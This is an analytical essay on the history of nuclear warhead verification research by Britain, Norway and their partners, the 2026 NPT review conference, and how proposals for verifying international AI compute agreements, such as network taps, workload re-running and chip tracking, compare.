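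Norway and the United Kingdom began in 2007 by looking for specific technical solutions that would work during dismantlement. By 2015 they had concluded that generic solutions "may not be readily deployable in practice", because treaties have different aims. They thought that whether verification was possible at all depended on the treaty's purpose and on how much information and access it allowed.

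Part of the difficulty is practical, since a host may ban an instrument from a sensitive area or inspectors may not have time to set it up. In the British exercise of 2010, Torland limited each visit to 75 minutes, which would rule out many measurements however accurate they were.

A deeper difficulty is that nobody can judge a measurement in isolation. A green light for plutonium adds useful evidence if the host has declared where each warhead is and inspectors have tracked this one from its base. Without that history, it shows only that the container holds plutonium. The host can't judge a disclosure in isolation either, because the risk of revealing one fact depends on what it has already revealed. Norway and the United Kingdom learned this partly from the 2010 exercise, in which the inspectors struggled to work out what they needed from one building because the scenario included too little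 about the rest of Torland's weapons complex.

The table shows how much the value of their instrument would vary from one agreement to another.

| What the agreement covers | What inspectors would need to establish | What the instrument could add |
|---|---|---|
| Storage of surplus plutonium | That the declared quantity of weapons-grade plutonium is in the store and stays there | A check on the grade but not on the quantity |
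| A ceiling on warheads deployed on missiles | That no missile carries more warheads than declared | Very little, because inspectors mainly need to count |
| Dismantlement of a declared number of warheads | That each object was a warhead and that all its fissile material came out | One check among several, if other evidence shows that the object was a warhead |
| Elimination of an arsenal | That no warheads remain anywhere | Nothing until inspectors find a suspicious object |

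Plant adds that the wording of a limit matters, because confirming exactly how many warheads a state has might require more intrusive inspections than confirming that the number is below a ceiling.

Norway and the United Kingdom's 2015 conclusion applies most to instruments that measure warheads, because those must meet a particular host's secrecy rules and address a particular inspecting party's fears about tampering. It applies less to seals, cameras and radiation detectors. Inspectors already use these under very different agreements, and VCDNP expects many of them to be adaptable to disarmament. The two countries also thought that a nuclear-weapon state could draw up generic plans for managed access before it had a treaty partner, and settle the details for each site later.

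### What invented scenarios can teach

Norway and the United Kingdom still saw value in generic research despite their conclusion. They argued that applying a generic tool to a specific invented scenario is an effective way to find out what would prevent the tool's use, and may suggest remedies.

Similar problems arose in several exercises. Adhesive seals caused trouble in Norway in 2009 and at Jülich in 2019. Inspectors lost track of their seals in Britain in 2010, and at Jülich in 2022 they accepted a spare terminal that nobody had declared authenticated. The exercises had different hosts, buildings and rules, so problems that recurred would probably also occur under a real treaty. A problem that appeared only once may have resulted from the scenario.

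Finding such problems early also does much less damage than finding them during a real inspection. When the inspectors at Jülich refused to confirm the dismantlement, the host asked an imaginary commission to investigate. The real commission under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles could not resolve the two sides' accusations of cheating, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. VCDNP concludes that once such disputes become public, each side can become fixed in its position. A camera that freezes for a few minutes could start one even if the host is honest and the inspector is careful.

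An invented scenario can reveal only the difficulties that its writers and players introduce, and Russian and Chinese officials have not played the host in the Partnership's exercises. Some failures were also due more to the players' inexperience than to any weakness in the method.

The most important lesson dates back to Field Test 34, whose organisers concluded that inspectors would almost certainly have to learn something about a weapon's design to be confident that it was genuine. Later research has produced much practical detail about seals, rooms and staffing, but it has not shown that inspectors can reach high confidence without learning anything classified.

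Knowledge of failures is useful only if people can find it. Plant recommended in 2019 that Britain collect the non-sensitive results of its verification research in one public place, as it had done for the work with Norway. One reason was to preserve what British institutions had learned.

### People and institutions

Several people have brought experience from one project to another. Hege Schultz Heireng co-wrote the Norwegian study of 2010 and later joined the Partnership's group on reductions. Plant led AWE's support for arms control before he became one of the programme's best-informed critics. Michael Edinger worked on the Partnership during his 15 years at the US State Department, and Laura Rockwood took part in the Trilateral Initiative as a lawyer for the International Atomic Energy Agency. Both co-wrote VCDNP's 2026 report.

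That report came out of a three-day workshop for 25 diplomats, military experts and officials from all the United Nations' regional groups. They simulated a negotiation about verifying warheads, using ideas from the earlier programmes. For example, they proposed letting a state change the form of its fissile material before the first inspection, so that inspectors could check its type and quantity without learning about the weapon it came from. So at least some possible future negotiators have practised using these ideas.

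Their choices were somewhat discouraging for the designers of information barriers. The participants spent much of their time on the Warhead Passport, a proposal from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in the United States. The host would declare each warhead's type and location. Sensors and seals would then show that no warhead had left the sites where the treaty allowed it, and a mathematical function would scramble the data so that inspectors could check a warhead's identity and status without reading its technical details.

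The passport system assumes that a host would find it extremely difficult to fake a whole system of bases, stores and transport that other countries already know something about. It does not measure the warheads, and VCDNP expects nuclear-armed states to accept this more readily than direct measurement. But the passport system does not verify dismantlement, and it leaves the initialisation problem unsolved because the objects under the seals are only presumed to be warheads. If states chose it as a first step, they could reuse much of the research on chain of custody but would not use the instruments for testing plutonium.

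The evidence on training has gaps. Norway and the United Kingdom described their student exercises as experience for the next generation of practitioners, but no one can confirm that without finding out what the students did next. Plant also noticed that Britain did not seem to have involved the Joint Arms Control Implementation Group, the military unit that carries out its existing arms control commitments. Its members would be obvious people to train if Britain expected real inspections.

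The smaller institutions have not lasted. VCDNP dates the UK–Norway Initiative from 2007 to 2015 and the Quad from 2015 to 2019, although other accounts have the Quad's research continuing until 2022. Some of their work has lasted, though. According to Plant, the Partnership's 14 steps came largely from a British concept. In 2024 the UN General Assembly began a process to set up a Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on disarmament verification, which VCDNP expects to start work in 2027. If the group begins and enough governments fund it, the subject would have an institution that does not depend on the enthusiasm of one or two governments.

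VCDNP worries most that skills will disappear before anyone needs them. The people who negotiated the American and Russian treaties are ageing, and younger diplomats have had no comparable talks to learn from. Workshops can pass on some of this knowledge, but participants in a simulated negotiation do not have to defend the result to a suspicious parliament or defence ministry.

### Did Britain want a capability or a reputation?

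Plant asked in 2019 whether Britain had become a disarmament laboratory or "merely a laboratory for the diplomacy of disarmament". In 1998 the government had promised a "significant national capability" for verification by the time British weapons entered multilateral negotiations. Plant thought Britain was closer to this than before, but that two decades of modest funding, aimed for most of that time more at diplomacy than at technical progress, had not produced a practical capability.

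Plant also pointed out that Britain had cut its arsenal several times without letting anyone verify the cuts. It talked comfortably about monitoring dismantlement, which he considered extremely unlikely in the near future, but seemed less comfortable when the work came closer to a real commitment.

His main example was the Quad's retreat from a "model verification protocol" to "model verification strategies", which he suspected reflected British and American unease. He thought Norway and Sweden would have liked the protocol more than any other result because it was concrete.

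The UK–Norway finding suggests a more innocent explanation for the change of wording. If inspection procedures depend on what a treaty declares and permits, anyone writing a detailed protocol without a treaty would have to invent most of those terms. Plant himself accepts that strategies may be more realistic. The change therefore cannot show whether the partners became too timid or learned something. Their failure to publish a detailed account of LETTERPRESS is harder to excuse, because they did not need a treaty to report on a completed exercise.

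Plant's own evidence also limits his charge, which fits the public programmes better than the research as a whole. He describes Britain's work with the United States as far more extensive than its work with Norway, and far less publicised. A government interested only in appearances is unlikely to have kept its most advanced work quiet for so long. Plant also reports that by 2016 AWE was assessing how different inspection regimes would affect security and proliferation risks at British sites, which he took as a hint of more serious preparation.

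The best answer is that the cooperation itself was the result. Norway and the United Kingdom described their ability to work together as central to the Initiative's achievements, and saw no barrier in principle to similar collaborations. They were judging their own work, but Plant, who is much more critical, makes the same case more forcefully. In 2007 many officials worried that any joint research would leak weapon secrets. Twelve years later, such research seemed unremarkable and, to many people, essential to disarmament. Plant counts this change as a success for the Initiative, and thinks the nature of the early work mattered more than its content.

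This is a good defence of the first few years but less convincing for the later ones, because a government can show only once that cooperation is possible. Later joint exercises have to produce something else, such as a better procedure or a partner who can judge Britain's claims independently.

The cooperation also brought together governments that were already friendly. Britain had one known technical exchange with China's weapons laboratory, and Plant assumed there had been no more. Britain also helped start regular meetings among the five nuclear-weapon states on technical disarmament issues, but Plant describes their discussions of verification as briefings, not joint research. Improving these relationships would matter most for a warhead treaty, but there is little evidence that they have improved. VCDNP nevertheless recommends that nuclear-weapon states revive contacts between their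 laboratories, partly because scientists who know one another may find later negotiations easier.

### Missing methods or missing will?

Researchers who work on verification tend to see technical obstacles to a warhead agreement, while diplomats often blame politics. VCDNP's history adds a simpler explanation for why earlier treaties did not include warhead measurements. Their negotiators mainly wanted to prevent a surprise attack, and a warhead in storage could not be used in one, so they counted missiles, submarines and bombers.

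There is some evidence that inadequate verification methods have held agreements back. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of inspections. They settled in 1963 for a partial ban that each side could check from outside the other's territory. VCDNP attributes the end of the Trilateral Initiative to a loss of political momentum, but also mentions the unsolved problem of authenticating equipment and disagreement about what would make disarmament irreversible. Plant thinks the difficulty of building equipment both sides can trust has also limited what treaties require that equipment to do, and gives New START's simple radiation checks as an example.

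A better way to measure plutonium, however, would not have settled the disputes around the end of New START. Its inspections had worked without an information barrier or any other unproven instrument, but the treaty still expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that at the conference that spring, Russia and China urged the United States to consider Russia's proposal to keep the treaty's limits for one more year. The United States wanted talks among all five nuclear-weapon states, but China's representative replied that his country had no interest in them.

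Governments that want an agreement have sometimes avoided the hardest measurements. South Africa dismantled its weapons before it let in international inspectors, then allowed them to go "any time, anywhere" to reconstruct what it had done. Between 1993 and 2013, the United States bought uranium from Russian weapons after Russia had diluted it for use in power stations. American monitors checked the process with measurements, documents and continuous monitoring of the plant. Neither arrangement would be enough for a treaty that let rivals keep some of their warheads, because South Africa kept none and the uranium deal did not limit Russia's arsenal.

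Verification methods may matter little to a particular government. Even a perfect information barrier would not change Britain's calculations about the size of its nuclear force or the limits it would accept. According to Plant, Britain sizes its force to get past the missile defences around Moscow, and had already cut it close to what it thought this required. He did not expect Britain to accept limits without large reductions in Russia's nuclear capabilities and probably some restraint on Russia's defences.

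Political disagreement is the immediate obstacle to a treaty, at least in 2026. The research still has value, because verification methods could become the next obstacle if politics improved. Suppose there is a 10% chance that nuclear-armed rivals will want a warhead treaty in the next 20 years, and a 50% chance that they could then agree on how to verify it. The chance of a treaty would be 5%. Research that raised the chance of agreement on verification to 80% would raise the chance of a treaty to only 8%. If the chance that the rivals want a treaty were 60%, the same research would raise the chance of a treaty from 30% to 48%.

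These numbers are invented, but they show why the research looks unproductive when relations are bad. They also show why waiting to start it is risky. Britain's scientists began their main programme in 2000 and did not complete a realistic monitored dismantlement with their closest ally until 2011, and governments that started only after deciding to negotiate might not have that much time.

Political will and methods are not independent, although the calculation treats them as if they were. VCDNP points out that how much confidence is enough is a political judgement, so a government may accept weaker evidence if it badly wants an agreement, and can always ask for better instruments if it doesn't want one. Research may make that excuse harder to use, but it may also give the same government a response when others accuse it of doing nothing.

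### The 2026 review conference

Des Browne had hoped that visible work on disarmament would help hold the NPT together. There was little sign of that at the 2026 review conference in New York. Diplomats from 130 states met for four weeks, but the conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so.

The final dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on it, and Iran refused to accept it, especially after American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) compares this with the conferences of 2015 and 2022, which also deadlocked over a single regional issue. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) agrees that the war with Iran was a major cause of the deadlock, but also blames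 the five nuclear-weapon states for resisting serious disarmament talks.

Goodman is probably right about why the conference failed, but we can learn little from that about whether the nuclear-weapon states wanted to disarm. The successive drafts are better evidence. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and importance of their weapons. The last draft included only a call for "constructive dialogue", which might help later arms control discussions. Even without the dispute over Iran, the conference would not have committed anyone to negotiate.

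The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the first draft also mentioned a successor to New START, the dismantling or conversion of plants that make fissile material, and moratoriums on producing it. By the last draft, all of these had been removed or weakened, but a reference to verification remained. This fits Plant's concern that nuclear-armed governments find verification easy to support because they give up little by doing so. It does not prove that they use verification as a substitute for disarmament, since the reference may have survived simply because nobody objected to it.

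The day before the conference ended, the United States, France and Britain also offered to improve the detection of nuclear tests, as part of a joint statement on reducing nuclear risks. Governments that would not promise cuts could evidently still cooperate on technical work. Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation* (Khotcholava, 2026), an article for the UN's disarmament research institute, described continuing divisions over disarmament. The parties will not hold another review conference until 2031.

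### What would show whether the research mattered?

The research was meant to help negotiators, but nuclear-armed states have held no negotiations on a treaty to dismantle warheads since the UK–Norway Initiative began in 2007, so the lack of a treaty does not show that the research failed. Preparatory research can also take a long time to become useful. Seismologists' early work on detecting explosions later helped make possible a monitoring network for the test-ban treaty, and much of that network operates today, though the treaty has not entered into force.

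If governments do negotiate about warheads, their records could show whether the research helped. The clearest sign would be that negotiators took a treaty procedure from a particular exercise, or that AWE or one of the partnerships persuaded a host to accept a measurement it had previously refused, by showing how to do it safely. A similar procedure in the treaty would not be enough on its own, since competent negotiators might have thought of it anyway. Their drafts and memoirs would have to show that the earlier work saved them time or changed their minds.

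Evidence that the research did harm would be in different files. When allies asked for verified reductions, ministers might have offered more research instead, or partners might have softened their criticism to protect a joint project. Officials could have cited the many problems found in the exercises as a reason to refuse inspections. Britain's internal papers could settle some of these questions, but governments rarely publish them quickly.

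The research would make little difference if negotiators chose methods of tracking or counting warheads that did not draw on it, or if they had to start again because the people and documents were gone. It would also have made little difference if Britain and the other sponsors would have followed the same nuclear policies without it. Comparing the sponsors with nuclear-armed states that did no such research would give only weak evidence of its effect on policy, because those states differ in many other ways.

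Britain could provide some evidence of what its research has achieved without waiting for a treaty. Plant notes that a replacement for its Trident warhead might remain in service into the last quarter of this century, so choices about the warhead's design and the facilities that handle it may determine what inspectors can do for decades. The government could show a practical result by explaining how its research had changed those choices. Plant also suggests that a future government might want to verify reductions Britain has already made. It would then have to decide which records, sites and retired components to show other countries, and they could judge how far two decades of research had prepared it to do so.

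## How do proposals for AI verification research compare?

Since at least 2023, researchers have been working out how governments could check one another's compliance with limits on artificial intelligence, although governments have not agreed on any. Most proposals concern the largest AI models. To train one, a company uses specialised chips to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Running the finished model is called inference. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Such work needs data centres, which inspectors can visit, but the result is a file that anyone with access can copy.

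AI verification research has the same basic aim as warhead verification. Harack and his colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describe it as showing one party that another is following agreed rules while both keep their most important secrets.

### What the main papers propose

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a three-part design. The chips' built-in software would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights, which an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough records of each training run to prove how it had produced those weights. Governments would monitor the supply of chips so that nobody could collect a large number in secret.

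In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) asked whether governments would accept AI verification. He found that the strongest inspection systems for non-proliferation, missile limits and nuclear tests had no known major failures. He concluded that, with enough preparation, AI verification would be no harder than what governments had already managed. They would need private, secure and affordable ways to inspect chips, and a limited first system that they could expand quickly.

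Baker's precedents are treaties that governments put into practice, and none of them required inspectors to measure a secret warhead. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) also draws on a system built for other purposes, the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks against military use of nuclear technology. The first of Baker's two preparations is closer to the warhead researchers' problem, and no host has yet accepted an information barrier for routine inspections. The nuclear record is therefore less encouraging for that preparation than for the rest of his argument.

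Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). MIRI's *Summary* (2026) reduces their subject to where the chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting AI systems can do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) then proposed an agreement, led by the United States and China, to limit the scale of training and ban dangerous research. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) analyses several possible agreements. According to IAPS, a research institute whose staff contributed to it, the team made pessimistic technical and political assumptions to make its conclusions more robust.

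Baker and colleagues, most of them at the RAND research institute, combined the methods into six layers.

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Record what each chip does, for confidential analysis | It has unsolved technical problems, and the chips' suppliers may be untrustworthy |
| Network taps | Intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
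| Power meters and other sensors | Check that the declared work accounts for all the computing a site has done | The analysis probably needs separate, trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations safely | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistencies in what they say | Some may lie successfully |
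| National intelligence | Collect evidence through spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries find the evidence hard to check |

They think each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. But they acknowledge that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against determined cheats, and that a host could probably get around the first three layers today. The layers may also be less independent than they look. Taps and sensors both depend on the building's physical security, so an intruder might defeat them together, much as a single decision at Jülich undermined several of the inspectors' checks.

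### Who is asking for the research, and who is paying

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, assessed the letter in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* and reported that over 1,300 employees had signed it. They believed that their companies were close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that the US government should build the capacity to slow it through international coordination. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

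The Institute for Progress recommends that government and industry set up a consortium to award grants and prizes, organise test sites and build a data centre whose work outsiders could verify. It also recommends research programmes at the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The equipment would be expensive. A single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack over $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes tens of millions.

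The Institute for Progress estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side of AI verification, even by some optimistic counts. That is several times the seven full-time staff AWE had on warhead verification in 2012, but AI verification is a broader subject.

The United States and China, whose agreement would matter most, have promised very little. Berkowitz (2026) reported in September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that they would begin a dialogue by November. Before the September summit, Kimmel had warned in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that trust was low and that earlier talks had turned into exchanges of grievances.

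On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. The two countries had also agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails. The dialogue may build trust, but it has not produced any limits that inspectors could verify.

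### How inspectors could re-run a data centre's work

The most detailed design for a single method is Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper. Cankaya assumes that the host is a government colluding with all its companies, and that the inspecting party is an equally capable rival trying to steal secrets. The system would work in five steps:

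1. Inspectors install network taps in the data centre. Each tap copies the data that passes between the machines.
2. The tap converts the data into a short code, or hash, as the host did with the photographs at Jülich. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the data.
3. The inspectors receive only the signed codes. The host keeps the data.
4. The inspectors later choose some of the codes at random. The host must enter the matching data into a sealed group of computers with no outside connection. If it enters anything else, the codes will not match.
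5. These computers run the declared program again and check that it reproduces the recorded results. They then release an answer in an agreed form, for example that the host used only approved models, and erase their memory.

The re-run exposes false declarations. If a host secretly trained a model and declared the work as inference, running the declared program would not reproduce the data that the taps had recorded.

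Parts of the equipment already exist. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that manufacturers sell large numbers of devices that split light from optical fibres, and that stock exchanges use fast taps. But researchers still don't know exactly what secret work would escape the taps, or whether splitters will work on the links between AI chips.

Inspectors can reduce their work by checking a random sample of jobs. If they re-run one job in 1,000, a host that slipped in 100 forbidden jobs would have about a 10% chance of being caught, and one that slipped in 3,000 would have a 95% chance. Cankaya argues that a host is deterred if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds what it hopes to gain. With a 10% chance, the penalty would have to be more than ten times the gain. The method is therefore better suited to detecting a long training run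 than a few forbidden uses of an approved model.

False alarms would be a serious problem. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day. If equipment used honestly produced one mismatch per million checks, three million checks a day would produce more than 1,000 false alarms a year. A cosmic ray can cause a mismatch, and running the same model twice does not always give exactly the same result. Cankaya wants tests to establish the usual causes and an agreed procedure for investigating each mismatch and attributing it to error or malice. The warhead teams faced a milder version of this problem when they tried to interpret a red light.

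### What has anyone built or tested?

Two small companies are building prototypes. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system for re-running work, with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips.

The other company, Lucid Computing, is installing equipment on two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, at a government-funded research institute in Europe. In *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the company promises to check where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model they have loaded. It expects the work to take 18 months.

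The institute will run the attacks on the system and set its own test plan, which Lucid will not review in advance. Both have agreed to publish failures as well as successes. This is better than the practice in Norway and at Jülich, where nobody seems to have tried to cheat. But Lucid has only announced the plan and has no results yet.

Its targets show how far the technology has to go. One is to estimate computing work from electricity use with an error of no more than 10%. On 16 chips, a 10% error is less than the work of two chips. The same error across a data centre with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 10,000, enough for the kind of training an agreement might limit. Errors on separate servers might partly cancel out, but a host would try to push them all in the same direction.

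Lucid itself says that 16 chips are not a frontier cluster and that nobody has worked out how to scale up to 100,000. It also cites Amodo's review of the field, which found that the mathematical methods had advanced well but that physical security and tap installation were not on track. Nobody had begun attacking the re-running method to find its weaknesses.

The Institute for Progress goes further and proposes a contest. Teams would make mock agreements about small clusters and win prizes for cheating without being caught or for catching others. The institute acknowledges that contestants could not match a hostile intelligence service. Still, like Field Test 34 and unlike most of the warhead exercises, the contest would produce evidence about detection.

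### Training limits and the information barrier

A simple agreement might cap the number of calculations a developer may use to train a model. Inspectors could estimate the total from the number of chips, their speed, how fully the developer used them and for how long:

calculations = chips × top speed × share of capacity used × time

In an invented example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second would perform about 10²⁵ calculations in 30 days at 40% of capacity. If the developer persuaded inspectors that the chips had run at only 20%, it could train for twice as long under the same cap on calculations. For this reason, the unsolved research problems that Baker and colleagues list include estimating how fully a developer could have used its chips.

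Power meters could help distinguish training from inference. According to the Institute for Progress, training tends to use more power, with sharp peaks when thousands of chips work in step, while inference tends to use less power and use it more evenly. But a developer might disguise one as the other, though doing so would have drawbacks. A host can similarly deceive a plutonium detector by adding other radioactive material.

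The cap is a stand-in for how dangerous a model is, which is what governments care about. Scher and Thiergart chose it because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to define a better rule. Baker and colleagues also warn that inspectors could verify a technical rule perfectly without reducing the risk. Weapons-grade plutonium is likewise an imperfect stand-in for a warhead, although the test for it was based on well-understood physics. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the related objection that arms control relied on physical measurements that trained experts could check against objective standards, whereas AI has no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour before it happens. This objection is strong against treaties about what a model might do, but weaker against limits on how many chips a developer may use, because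 chips and electricity can also be physically measured.

An information barrier for AI would protect a more valuable secret than one for warheads. A leaked gamma-ray spectrum might help a rival estimate the size of a pit, but leaked weights would give it a working copy of the model. The model's size makes it harder to steal, though. If the weights filled one terabyte and a hidden channel carried 1,000 bits a second, copying them would take about 250 years. A few numbers can reveal a pit's radius and thickness, so even a very slow leak would be dangerous in warhead verification. A slow leak could also expose small secrets about an AI model, such as a training method.

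The Institute for Progress also describes a system much like the UK–Norway instrument, in which a trusted AI examines the secret data, reports only whether the host broke the agreement, and then has its memory wiped. The institute acknowledges that the host could prepare data to manipulate the AI, and it expects a constant contest between attackers and defenders. The British and Norwegian software had a narrower task, so an inspector could more easily examine everything it did.

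Britain and Norway hoped that designing an instrument together would help both sides trust it. Cankaya instead assumes that neither side will ever trust a complex chip made by the other, however carefully it inspects the chip. Each side would supply its own simple processors to compute the codes, and the two sides would compare the results. The host would also receive a copy of everything the taps sent out, to confirm that they sent only codes. It would then matter less who was last alone with the equipment, though both sides would still need to inspect the cables and guard the equipment.

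### Letting inspectors into a data centre

Warhead inspectors leave after taking their measurements, but the equipment in Cankaya's design would have to stay in place because a data centre runs continuously. People would have to monitor the perimeter, the cables and everyone who entered, including repair engineers. Sensors would detect unusual radio signals or sounds that might leak secrets, but could send the inspectors only an alarm. Such a system could not be installed within Torland's limit of two 75-minute visits.

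Baker thinks hosts could tolerate this level of access. Nearly all countries have disclosed where their civil nuclear facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union also disclosed the locations of nuclear weapon bases. He roughly estimated that inspecting AI chips in data centres would cost about as much as existing non-proliferation inspections, or less. Cankaya hopes to keep the cost of the equipment below 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1%, which would be $300,000 and $30,000 for a $3 million rack.

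Companies are constantly building data centres, so they could include space for seals, taps and guards from the start. Weapons plants are much harder to adapt or replace.

Some mistakes would also do less damage in AI verification. The inspectors at Jülich could not repair the gap in their evidence. If taps in a data centre failed for an afternoon, inspectors would lose only a small part of the record of a large training run, which takes months. They would still have to inspect the equipment again, because an intruder might have tampered with it while the taps were down.

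### False declarations and hidden chips

The AI version of the initialisation problem is to establish whether a developer's chips did the work the developer declared. AI inspectors have an advantage because they can repeat a calculation. They can make their own reference by running the declared program on the declared data, while warhead inspectors have to find a genuine reference warhead.

This works only for computing that passes through a tap. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* divides methods into those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its permission, and those that depend on special rules for hardware. Finding hidden data centres depends mainly on the first group. The Institute for Progress wants American intelligence agencies to look for them with satellite pictures, infrared sensors, spies, intercepted signals and records of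 chip sales.

Nuclear inspectors learned from their failures how important it is to look for undeclared facilities. According to Baker, the International Atomic Energy Agency's original system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, governments greatly strengthened the system. The agency's inspectors now investigate suspicious sites using tips from national intelligence agencies. The warhead verification programmes were also late to address the problem of undeclared items.

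A large data centre uses much more power than a bunker full of warheads, so it should be easier to find, but chips are harder to count than warheads. If a country had five million advanced chips and its records were 99% complete, 50,000 chips would be unrecorded, and a developer could spread them over several sites. An agreement would also have to deal with chips that companies sold before anyone began tracking them, just as a warhead treaty would have to start from whatever stockpile a country chose to declare. Old chips become much less useful as better ones appear, so an untracked stock would matter less each year, whereas a hidden warhead can remain dangerous for decades.

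### Countries without leading AI companies

No treaty divides countries into those that may build advanced AI and those that may not. With an American company's permission, a Norwegian could examine its model weights without either country breaching anything like Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But countries without leading AI companies have no equivalent of Article VI to support a claim to a role in verification.

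They can still take part in the research. The Institute for Progress recommends that countries with national AI institutes develop verification capacity together. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, a post on the tomsmilton blog, argues that the British government should build on its early start with the AI Security Institute. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. Lucid's European test site is a small practical example, since the institute attacking the equipment is independent of the company that makes it.

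Proposals differ on when to involve other countries. James Acton wanted outsiders to take part early in the work on warhead instruments. The Institute for Progress accepts that foreign governments might distrust technology developed under American leadership, and would ideally involve them from the start or at least let them see the research. But it thinks speed probably matters more than international support.

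The warhead research gives some reason to doubt this, because nobody knows whether Russia and China would accept methods they did not help design. China could also resist American-designed equipment for AI verification, and no US–China agreement would work unless China accepted the equipment.

Chinese and Western researchers jointly wrote *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how the two countries could develop methods that both trust. The paper commits neither government and describes the mechanisms as varying in maturity. But Chinese authors are helping to define the problem at an early stage, which did not happen in the International Partnership.

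### Which differences favour starting early?

Because companies own the data centres, researchers can test their methods on real equipment without a government's permission. Anyone with the money can buy the chips used in Lucid's experiment, while Norwegian scientists never had access to a real warhead. Companies could also volunteer for pilot inspections, as Baker and colleagues suggest, long before governments reach any agreement. But companies have to protect their secrets from competitors and may refuse equipment that slows their work.

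Software is easy to copy, which is another reason to start early. A dismantled warhead is gone, but a company that deletes a model may have kept a copy, and no inspector can search every storage device. Verification therefore has to catch a forbidden model while the developer is training it. This requires records made during training, which a tap installed afterwards cannot supply.

Cankaya estimates that new AI hardware has a lead time of years, so designers would have to start early to include verification features. But AI hardware changes quickly, and developers might have moved on to another kind of chip by the time the design was finished. A British warhead, by contrast, may stay in service for decades, so the scientists who measured it could expect their results to remain relevant.

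The field has already changed direction once. Shavit and Baker based their 2023 proposals on features inside the chips. Cankaya now relies mainly on external taps that fit existing equipment, because a government cannot rule out that a rival has tampered with a complex chip. He wants a system that technicians could deploy within weeks or months. If the field changes direction again, research on seals, sampling and physical security should remain more useful than research on the inner workings of one chip.

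AI chips have many lawful uses, which makes the target of verification harder to define. Inspectors can confirm that a warhead, which has one purpose, is gone, but the same chip may train a dangerous model and later help design medicines, so they would have to monitor its use indefinitely. Baker and colleagues warn that such monitoring could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power, especially if the monitoring devices can also switch chips off. The UK–Norway instrument could embarrass a host or leak its secrets, but it could not disable the host's weapons. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any chip shutdown.

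Because there is no legal ban on sharing designs, early cooperation is easier, but there is also no common rule about what inspectors must never learn. Each company and government would have to negotiate its own. Export controls and commercial secrecy will impose some limits, and a government could tighten them at any time.

### Should research begin before an agreement?

Supporters of an early start argue that governments may suddenly want an agreement, perhaps after a serious accident, and will be able to use only the verification methods that exist by then. The Institute for Progress thinks governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. Better methods would let them restrict the most dangerous work and leave the rest alone. In *AI Verification* (2026), Harack makes a similar case for tools that would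 make rules credible without forcing companies or states to reveal their secrets.

British scientists worked for more than a decade before they completed a realistic warhead dismantlement exercise, which supports the argument about time. AI researchers can buy their test objects, so they may move faster, but they are also trying to finish before the technology changes again.

The record gives less support to the hope that better methods will produce an agreement. Amodo and the Institute for Progress both cite Project Vela, an American programme to detect nuclear tests. Vela is a favourable example because its sensors could work from outside Soviet territory. Looking for hidden data centres from space is similar, but installing taps in a rival's data centre is closer to inspecting its warheads. Decades of research on warhead inspection have not produced a treaty.

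Baker's suggestion of starting with a small system has better precedents. American and Soviet inspectors checked intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, and the Agency's inspections expanded from research reactors to all of a country's nuclear facilities. In each case, however, governments had already agreed to the first system. A voluntary trial by two AI companies might provide practical experience but would not give a government the right to inspect anything.

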